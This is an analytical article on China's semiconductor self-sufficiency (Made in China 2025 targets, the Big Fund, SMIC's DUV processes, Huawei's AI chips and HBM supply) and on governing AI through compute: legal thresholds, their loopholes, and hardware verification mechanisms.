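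Journalists and analysts soon treated the two figures as chip targets. Chai, in *China IC self-sufficiency rate to reach 40% by 2020*, wrote that the plan "clearly outlines" them as self-sufficiency rates for integrated circuits (ICs, or chips). But Li Yizhong, a former industry minister, still described the goals as covering key components in general, at 40 per cent by 2020 and 75 per cent by 2025, according to the South China Morning Post.

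The figures for chips are in the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, a September 2015 document from the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower.

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip market | $118bn | $173bn | $245bn |
| Chinese chip output | $48bn | $85bn | $184bn |
| Output as a share of the market | 41% | 49% | 75% |

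If output and the market each grew at a steady rate between 2020 and 2030, the share in 2025 would be about 61 per cent. In *Made in China 2025*, a paper written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) point out that these figures are projections but then treat them as goals. They conclude that China missed the 2020 figure by a wide margin.

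The roadmap's starting figure of 41 per cent for 2015 is doubtful. Market researchers put Chinese production at well under a fifth of the country's chip market in the early 2010s, so the roadmap's figure must measure something broader. The roadmap also projects output for chip design and packaging, and its total probably adds up the sales of designers, fabs and packaging companies. If so, the same chip can be counted up to three times.

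### Why estimates of self-sufficiency differ

The market research firm IC Insights calculated that chips made in China equalled 15.9 per cent of the value of chips used there in 2020, according to Evertiq's *China to fall far short of its ‘Made in China 2025’ goals*. TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and other foreign companies made most of those chips in their Chinese fabs. The share was 5.9 per cent when counting only companies headquartered in China. For 2021, Shen reports 16.7 per cent with the foreign-owned fabs and 6.6 per cent without them.

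The figure that includes foreign-owned fabs has grown slowly. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025), which continues the IC Insights series, forecast that fabs in China would make chips worth $33.6 billion in 2025. That is 18.4 per cent of the $183 billion market, close to the 19.4 per cent that IC Insights had forecast four years earlier.

A Samsung fab in China can supply Chinese phone makers in normal times, but Beijing can't rely on it to make chips for Huawei in a dispute with the United States. The lower figure, which covers only Chinese-owned companies, is therefore a better measure of the supply China could rely on in a dispute, although it is probably too low. IC Insights valued a foundry's output at the price the foundry charged, while the market total reflects the higher price at which the designer sells the finished chip. Chinese foundries accounted for $6.0 billion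 of the $8.3 billion of chips that Chinese-owned companies produced in 2020. If designers sold the foundries' chips for twice what they had paid, the Chinese-owned share would be 10 per cent.

Other estimates are much higher. All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* puts self-sufficiency at about 33 per cent in 2024 and reports a plan by 13 Chinese chip executives to reach 80 per cent by 2030. Blaugher and colleagues give 16.6 per cent for 2020 and expected about 30 per cent by the end of 2025. Those two numbers probably come from different methods, so they may not show a real near doubling in five years. An estimate might count the number of chips instead of their value, or include chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad.

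Estimates of the market's size also differ. The research firm Omdia expects China's semiconductor market to grow by 92.9 per cent to $812 billion in 2026, according to TechNews' *2026 年中國半導體市場規模上看 8,120 億美元，記憶體市場將暴增 262.9%* (2026). This implies a 2025 market of $421 billion, more than twice the TechInsights figure, and would reduce self-sufficiency that year to 8 per cent. CFi.CN's *中国半导体加速突围 全球份额升至27.4%* (2026), on the other hand, puts the Chinese chip industry's 2025 sales at 1,733 billion yuan, or about $240 billion. Dividing that by the TechInsights market figure gives a self-sufficiency rate of over 130 per cent, which is absurd for a country that imports so many of its chips.

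### The Big Fund

China invests in chips mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The 2015 roadmap already recommended a second and third phase of the fund.

| Phase | Year launched | Capital | At the exchange rate of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7bn yuan | about $22bn |
| Second | 2019 | 204.2bn yuan | about $29bn |
| Third | 2024 | 344bn yuan | $47.5bn |

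The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies supplied most of the fund's money. The fund buys shares in chip companies, so, unlike the money in an American grant, part of its capital may come back with a profit. The first phase went mainly to fabs, and later phases put more emphasis on equipment and materials.

Blaugher and colleagues estimate that China's state-led investment in chips passed $150 billion between 2014 and 2024, about three times the money in the American CHIPS Act. The first two phases of the Big Fund made up only about a third of China's total, and much of the rest came from provinces and cities. The fund's third phase would raise the total to nearly $200 billion.

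Spreading money among so many officials led to waste. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen 2025), a study for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that investment by government funds across all industries grew more than fivefold from 2015 to 2020, and that local governments backed duplicate and inefficient projects. The best-known failure in chips is Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), which planned to spend 128 billion yuan, almost as much as the Big Fund's entire first phase, on a fab for 14 nm and 7 nm chips. It ran out of money in 2020 without having produced a chip for sale, and the local government took it over and dismissed the staff.

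In July 2022, China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of the Big Fund's president, and soon afterwards of several managers at the company that ran the fund. Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group the fund had backed, received a suspended death sentence for corruption in May 2025. Unigroup had borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on its bonds in 2020. But not all the money was lost, because YMTC, the flash-memory maker that Unigroup had founded with the Big Fund's help, survived and is now one of China's two leading memory companies.

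### Gains in older chips

The results are much better for logic chips of 28 nm and above. Chinese companies' share of world capacity for these chips rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023, according to Blaugher and colleagues. SMIC, a state-backed foundry in Shanghai, became the world's third-largest by revenue in early 2024, though its share was only 6 per cent.

China made 484 billion chips of all kinds in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015 (Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). Most must be very cheap. TechInsights expected Chinese fabs to produce $33.6 billion worth of chips in 2025, which works out to an average of about seven cents each, whereas an AI processor sells for thousands of dollars.

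In May 2025, Boullenois and colleagues listed older chips among the industries where Chinese supply had outgrown domestic demand. The oversupply seems to have eased since then. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese foundries ran at full capacity, raised prices and made money in the first half of 2026, largely by selling to Chinese customers. It is too early to tell whether the fabs can stay profitable once the AI boom ends, since many more are due to open.

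### Subsidies compared with revenue and with GDP

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, released a database in June 2026 that tracks state support for 525 of the world's largest manufacturing groups from 2005 to 2024. It shows that chipmakers based in China receive outsized support, according to *OECD data show China-based semiconductor makers receive outsized industrial support* (Hsiao, 2026). An earlier OECD study put state support in 2014–18 at roughly 30 to 40 per cent of revenue for SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, compared with a few per cent for most large foreign chipmakers. Yet Goldberg and colleagues conclude that China is no outlier "given its market size".

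The two findings are compatible because the OECD compares the subsidy with the revenue of the companies that receive it, while Goldberg and colleagues compare it with the size of the economy. Suppose two countries each give their chipmakers $10 billion. The first has a GDP of $10 trillion and chipmakers with revenue of $20 billion, so its subsidy is 50% of revenue and 0.1% of GDP. The second has a GDP of $1 trillion and chipmakers with revenue of $100 billion, so its subsidy is 10% of revenue and 1% of GDP.

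| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy ÷ chipmakers' revenue | 50% | 10% |
| Subsidy ÷ GDP | 0.1% | 1% |

China resembles the first country, with a huge economy and chipmakers that are still fairly small. South Korea and Taiwan are closer to the second.

The two sources also count different kinds of support. The OECD uses company accounts to estimate what a company gains from a cheap loan, or from a state shareholder that accepts a lower return than a private investor would. This matters in China, where much of the support comes through share purchases. Goldberg and colleagues add up announced policies. Comparing subsidies with GDP is a reasonable way to assess what a programme costs taxpayers, but comparing them with company revenue better shows whether they help a company undercut its rivals. China does stand out when subsidies are measured against revenue.

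### How SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV

SMIC has never received an EUV machine. In 2023 Huawei nevertheless began selling a phone with a 7 nm-class processor that SMIC had made using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the lens can gather, and k depends on the printing technique. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k of 0.27, the narrowest line they can print is 39 nm wide. The gap beside each line has to be about as wide, so the lines can repeat every 77 nm at best. In a 7 nm-class chip, the densest metal lines repeat about every 40 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and can print these lines in one exposure.

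With DUV, engineers have to split the pattern. They can print and etch every second line, coat the wafer again, and then print and etch the lines in between. For denser patterns, they print a line, deposit a thin film on each side of it and remove the original, which leaves two lines instead of one, or four if they repeat the process. They then need further exposures to cut the lines to length.

TSMC also made its first 7 nm chips without EUV, in 2018, so SMIC was following a proven method. At 5 nm, TSMC and Samsung both used EUV. TSMC's densest 5 nm lines repeat about every 28 nm, which a DUV machine can achieve only by splitting each pattern into four. Analysts who took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor in December 2025 found that SMIC had moved beyond its 7 nm process, but that the new process, though described as "5 nm-class", packed features less densely than TSMC's and Samsung's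 5 nm processes.

Every extra pass takes up expensive machines, adds coating, etching and measurement, and creates new chances for defects. Each pattern must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Extra defects reduce yield much more for large chips. If the additional steps raised the number of defects from 0.1 to 0.3 per square centimetre, the simple yield model used earlier implies that the yield of a one-square-centimetre phone chip would fall from 90 to 74 per cent, while that of an eight-square-centimetre AI processor would fall from 45 to 9 per cent. Making the processor as two chips of four square centimetres would raise the yield of each to 30 per cent. This is one reason for Huawei to join two smaller chips in a single package, as it did with its Ascend 910C.

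SMIC doesn't publish its yields. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm products and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. If the prices were per wafer, a working chip from SMIC would have cost more than four times as much as one from TSMC. A year later the newspaper reported that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had doubled to nearly 40 per cent. Chips made at that yield would still be expensive for a company competing on price, but Huawei's customers have few alternatives.

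### Huawei's output of AI chips

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei makes vary widely. In June 2025, a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. In September, SemiAnalysis put the figure for the year at about 800,000. Part of the gap may come from processors that TSMC made for an intermediary before it stopped supplying that company in 2024. Huawei could still package these in 2025, so its sales were not a good measure of what SMIC could produce.

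Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C processors in 2026, and up to 1.6 million Ascend chips before packaging that year. At two chips per package, 1.6 million would be enough for 800,000 processors. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (November 2026) cited broker research with a target of about 750,000 for a newer model, the 950PR. A range of 600,000 to 800,000 processors for the year is therefore plausible, but it is based on plans and targets, and nobody has published a count of finished processors.

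In September, Huawei admitted that it can't meet demand for its AI chips and brought its next training chip forward by nine months (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). That chip, the 960DT, is due in the first quarter of 2027 and should perform 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 reached about the same speed in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for its slower processors by connecting more of them.

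Huawei still has a strong position in China. Its chairman Eric Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend processors outsold Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects Chinese chips to make up more than half of AI chip shipments in China in 2026. Shipment figures count slow and fast processors equally, so the Chinese share of computing power is probably lower.

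### The shortage of high-bandwidth memory

The supply of memory may limit Huawei more than SMIC's chip production does. If each of the 750,000 processors needed two chips of eight square centimetres, Huawei would need 1.5 million working chips. A wafer holds about 65 chips of that size, and 26 of them would work at a yield of 40 per cent. SMIC would therefore have to process about 58,000 wafers a year, or 4,800 a month. That is not many, at less than a fifth of the capacity of TSMC's first Arizona fab, although phone processors compete for the same production lines.

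Each processor also needs several stacks of HBM. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and YMTC both had a record year in 2026, but no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*. SemiAnalysis had forecast in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per processor, that would be enough for 250,000 processors, about a third of Huawei's target.

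Huawei sells processors with HBM under its own name but has not said who makes the memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays claims from The Information that Huawei has told some customers the 960DT will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules bar from selling HBM to China, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The paper also relays a broker's statement that the price of one unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed dealers, but a price rise of that size fits a severe shortage.

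*Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, at a conference in February 2027. A good design would not end the shortage unless a Chinese fab could make it at a reasonable yield.

### Chinese equipment and lithography

Chinese fabs are replacing foreign machines faster than they are replacing foreign memory. Chinese-made equipment made up about 35 per cent of the tools installed in the country's fabs in 2025, up from 25 per cent a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Blaugher and colleagues give a lower figure of 16 per cent for late 2024, so the level is uncertain. The gains are largest in etching and depositing thin films, where the Chinese share has passed 40 per cent. Beijing reportedly requires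 chipmakers to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers before it approves an expansion (van Gerven, 2026, *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*).

Lithography is much further behind. The 2015 roadmap listed EUV machines as a goal, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even then, the laboratory would need to turn the prototype into a machine that can run day and night in a fab. In August 2026, Hsiao still named lithography and high-end measuring equipment as the main gaps. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reports a forecast that China will be 66 per cent self-sufficient at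 advanced nodes in 2035, which would leave it importing about a third of these chips.

### Subsidy, foreign machines and foreign restrictions

Subsidies probably explain most of the growth in China's capacity to make older chips. China's share of that capacity rose from 2015 to 2023, and most of that period came before the first country-wide US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. China's large home market and foreign companies also helped. Boullenois and colleagues attribute China's progress in memory chips partly to its pressure on foreign firms to produce there. But without subsidies, private investors would probably not have paid for so many fabs so quickly, given how long Chinese chipmakers took to become profitable.

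Foreign equipment matters most for SMIC's 7 nm chips. US exports of chipmaking equipment to China have increased almost fourfold since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026), and SMIC's best lithography machines came from ASML. State money helped buy these machines, so the effects of subsidy and equipment overlap. But money alone could not have produced a 7 nm chip in 2023, because no Chinese company sold a lithography machine that could make one.

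Foreign restrictions have probably held back SMIC's technology but greatly increased Huawei's sales of AI processors made in China. Without EUV, SMIC has had to use a slower and costlier process, and Blaugher and colleagues think the controls probably delayed China's advanced chip industry. But the controls also brought customers to SMIC and Huawei. TSMC made Huawei's best processors until the United States cut off that supply in 2020, and Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia while they could buy its best chips freely. Beijing now also presses those companies to buy Chinese chips, according to *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026).

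## Why AI training compute is treated as a point of control

China's shortage of AI chips matters to other governments because computing power is the input to AI that a state can most easily track or withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using computing power to govern AI. The 19 researchers who wrote it came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, and disagreed about which of the policies it describes would be desirable.

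### Four properties of compute

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to train a model, and skilled people to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain.

AI training compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Its owner needs permits and a grid connection, and the building usually shows up on satellite images. But the images don't show what the chips are doing, and most large data centres contain mainly ordinary servers.

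Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Two companies can't use the same processing time at once, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method, which is a piece of mathematics.

Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how fast each type runs. They can also estimate the compute behind a finished model. Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

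6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The research group Epoch AI gives the same figure. Many developers no longer publish these details, so Epoch AI often has to infer training compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders can therefore estimate compute only roughly, though it is easy to measure with access to the company's records.

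The AI supply chain is concentrated at TSMC, ASML and a few other companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares it with the market for nuclear goods. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties.

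| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and the contrast with data is less sharp than their summary suggests, because a company can keep a dataset private. The last column shows why they want to regulate the training of models as well as their use. Once someone has stolen or published a model, a few dozen chips may be enough to run a copy, and a regulator is unlikely to find them all.

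These properties would be of little interest if compute made no difference to what a model can do. In practice, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve:

error = a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the error by 11 per cent. Developers have found this seemingly small improvement worth roughly quadrupling their training compute every year. The curve does not reliably predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly.

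### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues say governments can use compute in three ways. The first is visibility, which means knowing who is building advanced AI. In the EU, for example, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*. Before such rules, governments usually learned of a new model when its developer announced it.

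Allocation means influencing who gets compute. A government can subsidise chips for university researchers, or several governments can share a laboratory, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN. The most important example today is the US export controls that limit China's access to AI chips, though smugglers get some chips past them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

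Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on AI developers by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But under these rules compute only helps to decide which models get the closest scrutiny, and the penalties are ordinary legal ones. Cloud companies come closer to enforcing rules through compute itself, because they can stop a customer's training run by suspending its account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this as practical today, though a suspended customer can move to a provider in another country or buy its own chips.

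### Compute and national power

Belfield writes that governments began to regulate the most advanced AI mainly because they feared it would help malicious people make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. Another national security concern is that rival states' armed forces and intelligence agencies can use AI to search satellite images and intercepted messages, plan operations, and find flaws in an opponent's software. If the best systems need the most compute, the country with the most compute should get them first. It can also run more copies of them. If AI speeds up research, including research on AI, an early lead might grow.

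The evidence supports only part of this. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's compute, the country had about two million at the end of 2025, a tenth of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

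The gap between the models is much smaller. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that, in tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When training compute quadruples every year, a lag of six or seven months corresponds to about a twofold difference in training compute. China, with a tenth of the world's compute, has therefore stayed closer to the best models than its stock of chips would suggest, at least in hacking.

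A lead in compute may matter more for how widely a country can use AI than for how good its best model is. A few months' lead in hacking could still be valuable in a crisis, but only if the armed forces can start using a new model within that time. However, private companies own most of the chips.

### How many chips a large training run needs

The number of chips in a training run depends on the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice (the utilisation) and the length of the run:

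chips = training compute ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × time)

Suppose a developer wants to use 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to the H100's, running at 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so each chip performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = 3.1 × 10^21 operations. The developer needs 10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21), or about 32,000 chips.

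The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger training runs. It assumes that each chip costs $34,000, the H100's price in 2022 according to Epoch AI, and uses 1.3 kilowatts, excluding cooling, based on the server that Sastry and colleagues describe.

| Training compute | Chips for 90 days | Cost of the chips | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | $110 million | 4 MW |
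| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $1.1 billion | 41 MW |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | $11 billion | 410 MW |

A university group with 100 such chips would need almost eight years to reach even 10^25 FLOP. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators mainly because they exempt nearly everyone, and the companies they do cover can afford the legal costs. A regulator can also apply the threshold before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

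But 32,000 chips is no longer a large number. By the end of 2025, 600 times as many H100-equivalents had been sold. The estimated number smuggled into China could support 20 such runs at once, and China's whole stock about 60, which helps explain how its developers stay within months of the leaders. By June 2025, according to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre had the computing power of 300,000 H100s and could have completed the run in ten days. The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. If that continued through 2026, the largest site could now finish the run in two days.

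The world's total AI computing power is also growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023 (Epoch AI). This growth makes a 32,000-chip cluster a smaller share of the total each year and harder to notice.

### Where legal thresholds stand now

Compute thresholds are in force in some places, but lawmakers elsewhere have dropped or weakened them.

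| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP in the draft decree | Act in force since 22 January 2026; accounts of the final decree conflict |
| New York's RAISE Act | Revenue of $500 million for the strictest duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

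In the EU, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk if it is equally capable.

That filter now covers many models. Epoch AI had found 33 above 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update to the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one.

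Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly. The increase alone would not help for long. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore take the EU back to roughly the number of models it had to deal with in mid-2025. If training compute keeps quadrupling each year, it will grow tenfold in 20 months.

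The American order required developers to report large training runs. It also required companies to report any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections between machines. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, a cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach that level. The 32,000-chip cluster in the example would have been exempt from the cluster rule, even though in three months it could do enough training to reach the order's threshold for reporting a model.

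South Korea's science ministry drafted a decree that would impose safety duties on models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP (Cooley, 2026). In December 2025 the ministry said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025). But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes the signed text as omitting the safety provisions, so it is unclear whether the threshold has legal force.

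New York's legislators replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million. Revenue is easier to audit than compute, and the threshold keeps small companies out of the definition. But a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it has any revenue, and so escape the strictest duties.

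### Ways around a limit on compute

Belfield admits that compute-based institutions would make much less sense if algorithms improved greatly or developers could easily spread training over many sites. Developers can also use compute after training, or copy a stronger model's outputs.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 3 × 10^24 five years later, which is below the EU's threshold. Training it in 90 days would then require 1,000 chips instead of 32,000. Epoch AI finds that chips' performance per dollar also doubles about every two and a half years. With both improvements, the chips for the run would cost around $8.5 million instead of $1.1 billion. A government that relied on compute alone could therefore keep a dangerous ability out of reach for only a few years.

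The usual reply is that leading developers also use better algorithms, and have more chips to run them on. New abilities should therefore still appear first at the companies with the most compute, giving regulators some time to prepare before others catch up. This seems right, although the lag in hacking ability suggests regulators may get only months.

Better algorithms also make it unclear which way a regulator should move the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the regulator has to lower the threshold to cover every model that could help someone design a dangerous virus, but raise it to cover only the leading models, so a single threshold can't meet both goals for long.

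Compute used after training also weakens thresholds. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000 takes about 100 times as much compute, and none of it counts as training. Ansari lists this among four known loopholes, along with improving an existing model with little compute, transferring abilities from a larger model, and enlarging a model after its initial training. Epoch AI could not estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from test scores, because those scores depend partly on compute used while answering.

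But the extra reasoning still takes chips. Control over chip supply may even become more important, because a country or company short of chips can't run a good model many times, however it obtained the model. If one copy of a model occupies 32 chips, the 32,000 chips that trained it can run 1,000 copies at once. Even before the newest reasoning models, companies used most of their AI compute to run models rather than train them. Growth in chip counts also understates growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents, which Epoch AI estimates rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Post-training compute is therefore a good reason not to rely on training thresholds, but it does little to weaken the case for controlling chips.

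Spreading a training run over several sites makes it harder to detect. A developer could divide the 32,000 chips among 20 buildings that each draw about two megawatts, too little to stand out. But the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a data centre. Start-ups have found methods that need less communication. According to Ansari, these companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

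That is still far from the frontier, since training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.6 per cent of the EU's threshold. The developer would also need at least as many chips, and probably more, because slow connections waste time. Regulators could then learn more from sales records than from satellite images. Splitting the work among several cloud companies is a more immediate problem, because each company would see only part of the run and might not recognise it. Regulators would need to combine the companies' records, which no regulator now does routinely.

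In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This takes very little compute. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a stronger model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^21 FLOP to write ten billion tokens of training text, less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold. The new model can then be much better than one would expect from its own training compute.

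Distillation seems the hardest of these methods to stop through compute controls, because it leaves almost no physical trace. Defenders of compute governance can reply that someone must first train the stronger model being copied, so the frontier still requires large clusters. Regulators could also add part of the original model's compute to the copy's total, but they would have to know that copying took place, and a developer hiding it is unlikely to report it. The better remedy is for companies to watch for customers who collect their models' answers on a large scale, which doesn't involve counting chips.

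### Surveillance and concentrated power

The dangers of compute governance grow as the controls become more effective. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use these controls to invade privacy, protect powerful companies and entrench authoritarian rule. Monitoring what customers run on rented chips could expose personal data or trade secrets. Belfield proposes to let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they comply with safety rules. This would give officials great power over any developer they disliked. A remote off switch for chips would be even more dangerous, since a hacker or a hostile government could take control of it.

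Sastry and colleagues suggest excluding small-scale and non-AI computing, using methods that reveal as little data as possible, and reviewing the rules regularly. They would also limit compute controls to risks serious enough to justify action in advance, and subject those controls to procedural safeguards. The chip-count example supports the first suggestion, because a regulator looking for runs of 10^26 FLOP has no reason to inspect home computers. But more efficient algorithms could lead officials to lower the threshold, and a rule for clusters of 1,000 chips would affect many more organisations.

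Power over AI is also becoming more concentrated even without such controls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple scenario where their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Governments could allocate compute to counter this, for instance by paying for chips at universities, or they could make it worse by licensing only companies that are already large. The outcome depends on courts, legislatures and other limits on the officials in charge, and Sastry and colleagues don't show that officials would be restrained in a country that lacks those limits.

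### Which hardware checks are feasible

Regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. Ansari found no independent technical system for checking those reports in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. His April 2026 taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying what their owners claim and enforcing rules. The table lists the main ones, some of which span two levels.

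| Feasibility | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records; recognising AI training from power and network use, if the data centre cooperates; coarse monitoring of electricity; inspections; suspending cloud accounts; export controls |
| Near-term engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers; a chip registry; software that checks a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of how a model was trained; off-switches built into chips |
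| Speculative | Requiring several governments to approve a run cryptographically; limiting the connections between chips |

Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. He did not test the mechanisms, so the table indicates how mature each idea is but does not prove that it would work against someone determined to cheat.

The methods available now suit a country that regulates its own companies. Cloud providers already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. Multiplying chip-hours by chip speed gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. Software has also distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. But no one has systematically tested this software against developers who disguise their work, and electricity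 use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a large climate simulation.

Checking a chip's location is the most promising of the near-term methods. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The network could show that a chip had left the country where its buyer promised to keep it, but not what the chip was being used for.

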